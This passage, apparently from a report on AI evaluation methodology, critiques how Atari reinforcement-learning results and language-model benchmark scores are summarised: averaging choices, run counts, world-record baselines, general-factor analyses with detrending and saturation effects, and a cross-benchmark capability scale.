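So the interquartile mean favours A, although A fails at most of the games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because a few huge scores can't dominate it and because it varies less between sets of runs than the median does. Those are good reasons, but they have little to do with finding neglected games. With 57 games, dropping the lowest quarter of the scores removes the equivalent of about 14 games. To measure failures, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average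 shortfall below 100%. It is 60% for A and zero for B. When no score is negative, it equals 100% minus the capped mean.

The capped mean has the opposite weakness. It can't distinguish an agent that scores 110% everywhere from one that scores 1,000% everywhere.

### Agent57 and the weakest games

Badia and colleagues at DeepMind used capped scores and low percentiles to compare their new agent, Agent57, with the best agents of the time. MuZero plans ahead with a learned model of the game. R2D2 learns the value of moves without such a model. Never Give Up (NGU) builds on R2D2 and adds a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The meta-controller in the fourth column is a component of Agent57 that the researchers also tried on a variant of R2D2.

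| Summary over 57 games | MuZero | R2D2 | NGU | R2D2 with meta-controller | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,622% | 3,422% | 5,462% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,936% | 1,360% | 2,358% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 50.3% | 64.1% | 93.3% | 116.7% |
| Games above human level | 51 | 52 | 51 | 54 | 57 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median, but also the lowest capped mean and 5th percentile. In the game *Venture*, it did no better than random play.

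The capped mean also shows how far MuZero was below human level on the six games where it fell short. Its capped mean of 89.92% implies a total shortfall equivalent to scoring zero on 5.75 games, so it must have averaged about 4% on those six. By the same calculation, NGU averaged about 53% on the six games where it fell short. Counting the games above human level does not show this difference, because the count is 51 for both.

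Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. It builds on NGU, and its main changes dealt with identifiable problems in particular games:

- In *Surround*, capturing the opponent earns a reward but sends the player back to the start, whereas wandering about earns the curiosity bonus. NGU estimated both kinds of reward with one network and played no better than at random. With a separate network for each, it played almost perfectly.
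- In *Solaris*, rewards arrive long after the moves that earned them. The researchers doubled the length of the sequences through which the network learns, from 80 steps to 160, and *Solaris* improved most.
- In *Skiing*, the only reward comes at the end of the run. An agent has a discount factor, which sets how much it values later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing, and with 0.9999 it counts for about 90% of its value. A fixed factor of 0.9999 took R2D2 past the human in *Skiing* but made its training unstable across the full set. Agent57's meta-controller instead chooses the discount factor and the amount of exploration for each game, based on which settings have recently earned the most points.

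In games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward. For these games, Agent57 uses the curiosity bonus from its predecessor, NGU.

Agent57 needed far more practice than the human player it was compared with. It passed the human on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The human had two hours, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With less training, Agent57's result would have been different. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 on *Alien* after 1 billion frames, less than half the human score, and 252,890 after 90 billion. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that an agent should not be called superhuman unless it also learns as efficiently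 as people do.

The comparison with MuZero is not quite like for like either, because Badia and colleagues copied MuZero's scores from the MuZero paper but reported the best average their own agents reached at any point in training.

### Different rules for the same games

Such differences in procedure were already common when *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviewed how researchers tested Atari agents. Researchers differed on whether to end a training game when the agent lost a life or only when the game was over. Some tuned their settings on a few games, some on the whole collection, and some separately for each game. They also differed on whether to report the score at the end of training or the best score along the way, which matters because agents can get worse with more training. When Machado and colleagues measured the agent DQN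 at four points in its training on 60 games, the final score was the highest on only 35.

They were also concerned that an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, because in the standard software the same moves always led to the same outcome. To show this, they tested an algorithm called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. They ran it on five games, with and without "sticky actions", a rule under which the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous move instead of making the new one.

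In *Asterix*, sticky actions reduced the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. In *Space Invaders*, the Brute's score dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's hardly changed.

An earlier study, using the older, predictable rules, found that the Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. A method can therefore score well on most games by using a trick that works on nearly all of them, and no average of the original scores would have revealed the trick.

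### World records in place of the human reference

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected to the human reference, which they called a beginner's level, although *Improving Weak World Models* describes the same player as a professional. They collected world records for 58 games and found that the median record was 4,400% on the usual scale. Rainbow, a leading agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of 200%.

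They then scaled the scores so that the world record in each game was 100%. On this scale, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% and beat the record in two games. When they retrained Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues had proposed, the median fell to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap under matching rules between DQN and Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN.

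Time limits affected the results too. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long the testers let it play. The retrained Rainbow beat one world record with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit.

These figures are less certain than they look, because Toromanoff and colleagues trained each agent only once on most games. World records are also a very demanding standard. Some were set by people who played for many hours, so a competent agent can still score a tiny percentage of the record in games where points accumulate with playing time.

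The Atari benchmark looks much closer to finished when scores are compared with the usual human reference than with world records. Agent57 beat the usual human reference on every game, but its median score against the records is 43.62%. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a later agent, LBC, averages 11,236% on the usual human scale but 76.67% on a capped world-record scale.

### How few runs lie behind a comparison

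An agent trained twice on the same game can get quite different scores, because its training is partly random. To see how this affects published comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods on a short benchmark, with 26 games and two to three hours of play per game. They trained each method 100 times on every game, whereas most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. The team then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the median.

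The medians varied so much that a reliable comparison would need roughly 50 to 100 runs per game. Using few runs also biased the median. For one method, SPR, the expected median differed by 3 percentage points between five runs and 100, which was more than a third of its lead over a rival. Another method, CURL, had seemed better than one called DER, but CURL's paper had used maximum scores instead of final ones. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

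They also re-examined results from 55 games with the usual, much longer training. The ranking of the agents depended on which summary statistic was used. Newer agents generally scored higher on the median and the interquartile mean, but seemed to do worse on games where they were below human level. For example, the agent IQN scored above 200% of human level more often than Rainbow did, but was less likely to clear lower thresholds. Badia and colleagues found the same kind of unevenness when they looked at low percentiles.

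Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing an interval with every average. To calculate it, an analyst randomly redraws the runs within each game many times and measures how much the average changes. The games stay the same, so the interval shows how much the result might change with new training runs, but not with new games.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Atari games, mostly to compare training methods, and many now report the interquartile mean. *ANO* (2026) reports it alongside the mean and median, using five runs per game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it for agents tested on modified versions of the games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) adds the optimality gap, on a "challenging set" of ten games.

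The choice of average still affects which agent ranks higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares two versions of an agent called IMPALA on 56 games, with three runs each. The version that chooses several moves at once has the higher mean, 1,801% against 1,655%, but the lower interquartile mean, 269% against 317%. The 95% intervals don't overlap on either measure, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the reversal. The rankings differ because the two averages give different weight to different games.

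Recent systems' scores can also be very uneven across games. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports its method's scores on all 57 games, including 833% on *Boxing* and 2% on *Beam Rider*.

*AtariBench* (2026) reuses 20 of the games, 11 of them shooters, to test models that process images and text. It uses games that a person can understand from the rules and a 30-second clip, and leaves out those with sparse feedback. This makes sense for short tests, but it excludes the sort of game that exposed the earlier agents' weaknesses.

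### What a low percentile can reveal

A low percentile of an agent's scores across games is a simple way to check whether an agent with a high average does badly on some of them. Unlike the generality index of Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, it doesn't depend on how other agents performed. It also includes games that every agent fails, which their model had to exclude.

The 5th percentile is a coarse measure because, with 57 games, it depends on an agent's three or four weakest games. It also doesn't show what they have in common. Badia and colleagues had to look at individual games to identify delayed rewards and difficult exploration as the problems.

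A good result on the lowest-scoring games is harder to interpret than a bad one. The 57 games were public, and Badia and colleagues knew which ones earlier agents had done badly on. They measured the effect of each change on ten of these games, most of them known to be hard, and the final result includes all ten. The changes are still general methods with no instructions for any particular game, and the meta-controller also improved R2D2. But scores on the same 57 games cannot show whether these methods would help with a game that is hard for some other reason.

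Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, warn that researchers will overfit to any measure that a paper must improve to be accepted. This includes capped means and low percentiles. The creators of the Atari collection had tried to limit overfitting by choosing their settings on a few training games and testing on the others. Later work followed this practice inconsistently, and Machado and colleagues urged researchers to return to it. The practice prevents researchers from tuning settings to the test games, but someone who already knows why agents fail at *Montezuma's Revenge* can still design a method with that game in mind.

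## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

Developers usually test a language model on many benchmarks, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other fields. If the models that are better at mathematics are also better at programming and science questions, improvement in a single capability might explain most of the progress.

Psychologists have debated the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single "general intelligence" was the cause.

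### From correlations to a general factor

The correlation between two benchmarks measures how closely the models' scores on one follow their scores on the other. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. A correlation matrix lists the correlations for every pair of benchmarks, as in this invented example:

| | Mathematics | Science | Computer use |
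|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Science | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Computer use | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales each of the three benchmarks to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best weights for this table are 0.64 for mathematics, 0.64 for science and 0.43 for computer use. This sum, the first component, has a variance of 1.9, so it "explains" 63% of the total (1.9/3).

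The second component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first. It gives mathematics and science weights of 0.30 each and computer use a weight of −0.90, and it explains 27% of the variance. A model with a high value on this component is better at mathematics and science than expected from its computer-use score, though it may still be good at computer use. The third component contrasts mathematics with science and explains the remaining 10%.

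Factor analysis is a related method that treats each score as partly due to factors shared across benchmarks and partly specific to one benchmark. If one factor has loadings of 0.84 on mathematics, 0.84 on science and 0.36 on computer use, multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces all three correlations. A factor with positive loadings on every benchmark is called a general factor. The one here accounts for 51% of the total variance but 100% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

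The same three correlations produce a figure of 63%, 51% or 100%, depending on the method and the denominator. The single factor's perfect fit also means little, since three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Testing whether one factor is enough requires more than three benchmarks.

### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), was the first study to apply factor analysis to language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they identified three factors in the scores of 29 models on HELM, a large suite of language tasks, and named them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to the small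 sample.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They had planned to group the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores did not fit that grouping. They instead fit a structure with a general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance.

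Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay by Greg Burnham, covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component of the scores explains about half the variance, and its weights on the main benchmarks are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30.

The highest figure comes from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), in which the first component explains 90% of the variance in scores. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports, but 58% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. His main analysis, which produced the 90% figure, therefore uses only the 19 models with scores on all five of the best-covered benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level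 science).

| Study | Models | Columns | Largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% of all variance |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 reasoning tasks | 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% of all variance |
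| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. Two of them refer only to shared variance, and the number of benchmarks also affects the percentage. If all the correlations equal r and there are K benchmarks, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With five benchmarks, that is 20% even when r = 0.

In small samples, chance inflates the share of variance that the first component explains. To measure this effect, analysts shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation, and repeat the analysis thousands of times. When Krakauer did this with 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component still explained more than 41% of the variance in one shuffle out of 20. With seven models, that threshold rose to 58%. The 90% he found in the real scores is far above chance.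 In every study, the correlations are mostly or entirely positive.

Epoch AI also publishes a chart that compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common, without using components. The median correlation between rankings is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although the chart's notes on method swap these two figures. The gap is small either way, so a mathematics benchmark predicts a model's rank in programming almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

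### One ability or many

Burnham offers two explanations for this pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once.

AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

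Scores on different benchmarks can be highly correlated whether or not they depend on a single ability. Suppose that mathematics, programming and computer use each need separate training data. A developer with a large budget can buy more of all three kinds than a developer with a small one. Its models will then do better on all three benchmarks, even if progress on one never helps with another. The first principal component of the scores would measure budgets, but it would look the same as one that measured a single ability.

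Krakauer cites a similar objection about human intelligence from Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that test scores would correlate even without a general intelligence if each test drew on a large sample of many small abilities, because the samples would overlap. Language models have an obvious source of overlap in their training data, much of which comes from the same internet text.

Burnham finds a hint of the contingent world in his second component. It has positive weights on benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights on some visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. The lowest five include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component does not simply measure overall strength.

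Burnham connects this "Claudiness" with Anthropic's focus on models that write code and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic did not invest similarly in advanced mathematics, and Claude did not become exceptional at it. This fits the idea that developers have to invest in each ability separately, though he calls the evidence weak.

The evidence for the second component may be weaker still. The component was barely larger than one would expect from random data. The five Claude models are successive products of one company, so they are closer to one observation than to five. Burnham also filled in missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, those probably include other versions of Claude, which would make the family look more distinct than its measured scores do.

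### A shared trend in time

Newer models score higher on nearly every benchmark, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly simply because both sets of scores rise over time. Krakauer estimated this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date. The line explains 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond.

The correlation between each benchmark and the release date is the square root of that share, or 0.69 for GSM8K and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond. If the models' deviations from the two lines were completely unrelated, the two benchmarks would still have a correlation of

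√0.47 × √0.72 = 0.58

To remove the trend, Krakauer replaced each score with its distance from the line. A model now has a high value if it did better than expected for its date. These deviations have a correlation of 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. If all the figures describe the same models, they imply an original correlation of about

0.58 + 0.47 × √(0.53 × 0.28) = 0.76

About three-quarters of the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond comes from the trend, but these two benchmarks are the least related pair after detrending. Across all five benchmarks, detrending lowers the first principal component's share of the variance only from 90% to 77%, which corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71. All ten pairwise correlations remain positive, and the first component is still far larger than chance would produce.

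The 77% may be too high, because progress does not follow a straight line. Krakauer himself found that an S-shaped curve fit the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond better. If scores on several benchmarks speed up and level off at similar times, subtracting a straight line from each leaves some of their shared trend in the data.

But detrending can also remove too much. If a single underlying ability has grown year by year, its growth is part of the trend, and subtracting the trend discards evidence for that ability. The detrended figure shows only whether models that score well for their release date on one benchmark also do so on the others. They usually do, perhaps partly because developers release large and small models at the same time.

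Epoch AI warns that the range of dates affects its own chart in the same way. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench results cover only models released since December 2024, whose order could more easily differ between benchmarks.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

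Krakauer also claims that the general factor has been in decline since early 2024. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond):

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

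In his account, all developers took the same approach in the second period, training larger models on more data. Afterwards they began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

The last row cannot support this, because it covers only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for a significance test. In his shuffled data, with seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component exceeds 64% in one shuffle out of 20, and it would do so more often with four models. A figure of 64% could therefore occur with a strong general factor or without one.

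He also reports a variance of 1.88 for the second component in this period, and treats a value above 1 as a sign of a second factor. But four rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 4, so a first component that accounts for 64% of it leaves only 1.44 for all the others. The mismatch seems to come from dividing by the number of models in one step and by one less than that number in another, which inflates the value by a third when there are four models. Correcting this lowers the value to 1.41. It also lowers the first period's second component from 1.24 to 0.83, which is below his threshold of 1.

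When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release and repeated the analysis at each step, the first component never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. He explains that the older models dominate this cumulative analysis and hide the later decline. That is reasonable, since a wide range of old and new models produces high correlations anyway, but it means the cumulative analysis provides little evidence of a decline. A test for a change of level did give p = 0.004, but as Krakauer notes, successive steps share nearly all their models, so they aren't the independent observations the test needs.

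His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, based on all five benchmarks and seven models in each period. These percentages correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. For a single pair of benchmarks and seven models, the 95% interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.42 to 0.98, and the one around 0.72 runs from about −0.07 to 0.96. An average over ten pairs is somewhat more stable, but all ten correlations come from the same seven models.

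Krakauer notes that the third period's 77% matches the detrended figure for all 19 models, and concludes that the whole field is now at this lower level. But the detrended figure pools models from 2023 to 2025, so it cannot show where the field stood at the end of that span.

### How saturation lowers a correlation

Even if the decline in correlations were certain, it would not necessarily mean that models are specialising. Correlations also fall when models become more alike in overall strength, which happens as a benchmark approaches saturation.

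Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.90. Then 81% of the variance on the second goes along with the first, and 19% does not. Now suppose that the models' scores on the first benchmark bunch up near the ceiling, so that their spread shrinks to 30% of what it was. The variance that goes along with it shrinks to 0.3², or 9%, of its former size, which is 0.81 × 0.09 = 0.073. The unrelated 0.19 stays the same. The new correlation is

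√(0.073 / (0.073 + 0.19)) = 0.53

Nothing about the relationship between the two benchmarks has changed. There is simply less variation in strength left for them to agree on.

The first component's share of the variance also falls when models differ less in ability. If five benchmarks all measure one ability, each with some unrelated variation, and every correlation is 0.90, the first component explains 92% of the variance. If the next group of models differs half as much in that ability, the correlations fall to 0.69 and the first component's share falls to 75%. This is very close to the decline that Krakauer reports, although the benchmarks in this example measure only one ability throughout.

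Between Krakauer's second and third periods, the average score rose from 59% to 80%. This makes some bunching near the maximum score likely, though it doesn't establish that the spread halved. Krakauer recognises that a saturated benchmark loses its variance and becomes useless for factor analysis, but he does not adjust the comparison between periods for this. One possible adjustment is to measure the disagreement between benchmarks in percentage points. If models were specialising, the typical gap between a model's programming score and the score predicted from its mathematics result should grow, whereas with bunching alone it would stay the same or shrink.

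Saturation may also explain one of his more surprising results, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which he takes to mean that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. MMLU-Pro is recent, so most of the models with scores on both benchmarks are recent too, and many of those are close to the maximum score on HumanEval.

Another argument for specialisation uses what remains of the scores after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between these remainders are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. When the first component weights all five benchmarks about equally, as it does here, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so if one is above zero,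 others must be below it. If the remainders have equal variance and add up to exactly zero, their average correlation is −1/4, whatever the models can do.

MATH and GPQA Diamond remain positively correlated, at 0.59, and so do GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. This suggests some difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. However, the correlation between the remainders of MATH and GPQA Diamond is unstable, falling from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each.

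### Thousands of models on one leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard offers a much larger sample. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,287 models on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following instructions precisely). The analysis used answers to individual questions rather than averages.

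The sample is effectively smaller than the number of entries suggests, because anyone could submit a model and many entries are slightly retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. These near-copies can create correlations. Suppose ten models show no correlation between two benchmarks, and ten near-copies of one strong model are then added, each scoring two standard deviations above the original average on both. The correlation across all 20 entries becomes 0.67. If the copied model instead scores two standard deviations above average on one benchmark and two below on the other, the correlation becomes −0.67.

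Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by discarding most of the entries. Hardy and colleagues kept them and estimated how much of the variation in scores is associated with different features of a submission. Differences in benchmark difficulty account for the largest share, 43%. Contributors (the people or groups who submitted the models) account for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2%, and its type of tuning for 1.9%. Contributors account for about 15% of the variation that benchmark difficulty doesn't explain.

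A contributor's name stands in for things the leaderboard does not record, such as training data, computing budget and recipe. Hardy and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the 8.6% to the people themselves. The figure does mean that entries from the same contributor resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence.

They then compared six possible structures behind the answers:

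| Structure | Misfit to correlations | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| One separate, unrelated factor per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

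Lower misfit is better. The last column gives the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which has a general factor plus an unrelated factor for each benchmark. It predicts unseen answers as well as any other structure and fits the correlations nearly as well as the most flexible one, which predicts unseen answers badly and probably fits noise. Separate, unrelated factors also predict very well, because an AI model's other answers on the same benchmark are a good guide. They fit the correlations worst, because they allow no connection between benchmarks.

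This is good evidence that benchmarks measure something in common and that each also measures something of its own, but it is weaker evidence for a single ability. The bifactor model reaches a median of only 0.80 on another common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual standard. Hardy and colleagues argue that such standards come from much smaller samples. But they also report that all six structures underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate, and that the flexible structures still fit well after the questions have been shuffled between benchmarks. In studies of people, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor, and nobody has checked whether they do so for language models.

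Only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% is also in the top 1% by the general factor, after adjustment for contributor and other features. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% are also in the top 10% by the general factor. An average score is therefore a fair guide to which models are broadly strong, but not to which one is the strongest.

### The role of model size

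On the leaderboard, the general factor is closely related to a model's size in parameters (the values set during training). Hardy and colleagues estimate that the general factor rises by 1.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and this slope hardly varies across their analyses. The factors specific to each benchmark change by only −0.08 to 0.13, except MMLU-Pro's, which rises by 0.52. This exception suggests that larger models know more facts than expected from their general level.

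*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls the general factor a proxy for model size. Across 19 BBH tasks, the average correlation between tasks is 0.64, but it drops to 0.48 after subtracting the score expected from each model's size. The largest factor accounts for 72% of the shared variance and follows size fairly closely. When the thesis builds size into the statistical model and replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, the largest factor accounts for only 41%, and the next two for 36% and 14%. The thesis concludes that the general factor was illusory.

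The paper's own results suggest that the S-shaped curves, rather than the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor. A version with these curves but no information about size gives almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. These statistical models also allow their factors to correlate with one another, so those correlations may account for some of what the tasks have in common. The average correlation of 0.48 among AI models of equal expected performance is also still substantial.

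A link with model size would not make a general factor illusory, because size is one of the causes of a model's ability. If adding parameters improves mathematics, programming and reasoning together, with no separate work on each, that fits Burnham's deep world. Release date is different because it reflects everything that developers changed over the years, including any training aimed at particular benchmarks.

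The leaderboard also contains evidence for the contingent world, because tuning models to follow instructions improved that ability without improving others. Models that their contributors had tuned this way scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to IFEval, but 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR. The MuSR estimate is unstable, but the IFEval estimate is among the most reliable in the study.

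Both comparisons are observational. Contributors with more money may train larger models and also use better data, and those who tune models to follow instructions may differ in other ways. Hardy and colleagues adjust for the contributor and the type of tuning, but not for anything the leaderboard doesn't record. The most natural reading is that some methods of improving a model raise scores on all benchmarks, while others raise them on only a few. If so, the strength of the general factor depends on which methods developers use.

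### Predicting results on other tasks

If models have only a few underlying abilities, their results on a small number of questions should predict how they will do on many other tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested this with a table of results that avoids several of the problems above. They used the same software to run 65 models from 26 organisations on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so the table has no empty cells and few near-copies. Their main analysis leaves out models that reason at length.

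An item response model with one general ability and several others was fitted to results from 55 of 65 AI models and tested on the other ten. From a new AI model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, it predicted scores on 112 tasks that the AI model had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. A version with a single ability did worse. This supports the view that a general ability helps predict scores but does not fully account for them.

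The 112 tasks were new only to the ten models being tested. The other 55 models had already attempted them, and their answers showed how hard each question was and which other questions it resembled. The method relies on new models having the same pattern of strengths as earlier ones. It would work equally well in a contingent world if developers kept working on the same things in similar proportions.

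Burnham proposes a test without this weakness. Someone would create a benchmark for an unusual skill, make sure its problems were not in any training data, and check whether the scores follow the general component. Models that lead on other benchmarks should lead on this one too in a deep world, but they should lose that lead in a contingent world, since nobody has trained for the skill. Retests on new kinds of problem, covered in a later section, come close to this test.

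Burnham sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. And benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known examples are not a fair sample of new tasks.

A very hard benchmark has a problem similar to saturation, because the models' scores are too close together. If every model scores between 0% and 3%, the differences are mostly luck, and the correlation with other benchmarks will be low even if a single ability determines scores on all of them. The new problems would have to be unfamiliar but easy enough for the models' scores to spread out.

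## Joining many benchmarks into one long-run scale

Benchmarks saturate within a few years, so no single one distinguishes between leading models over the whole period from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2026. But because scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together, an analyst can try to combine results from many benchmarks into one scale that covers the whole period.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) joined 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Three of them work at the research organisation Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and its models are among those ranked. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index, which it describes in its *Overview* as an independent product.

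### One curve for every benchmark

The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α (alpha). It then predicts every score with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the two-parameter item response curve again, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single problem, with the slope as the discrimination parameter. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope is high if the problems are about equally hard, because a small improvement can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. It is low if the problems range from trivial to nearly impossible, because scores then climb slowly.

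Suppose a benchmark has D = 2.1 and α = 3. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so α(C − D) is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 and the predicted score is 18%. Their estimate for GPT-5 is 2.65, which gives 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 and a predicted score of 84%. The table adds some models in between.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 11% |
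| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 49% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 63% |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 84% |

The curve runs from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't account for lucky guesses or for benchmark errors that can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

### How shared models connect the benchmarks

Suppose two more invented benchmarks, Old and New, both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 88% on Old and 27% on New. On the curve, these scores put X 2 units above Old's difficulty and 1 unit below New's, so New is 3 units harder than Old. Model Y has taken only New and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above New's difficulty and therefore 4 units above Old's. Y is thus 2 units more capable than X, and the method predicts that it would score 98% on Old.

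Both estimates depend on X. If X is unusually bad at the kind of task in New, the method will overestimate both New's difficulty and Y's ability. With many shared models, such quirks can cancel out, unless the models all have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Changing this limit made little difference overall, although lower limits produced more outliers.

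Even after this filtering, the scores fill only about a fifth of the table, and the gaps aren't random. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that coverage is spottier for smaller models because Epoch AI prioritises testing leading ones.

The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for extreme values. The fitting takes a few seconds.

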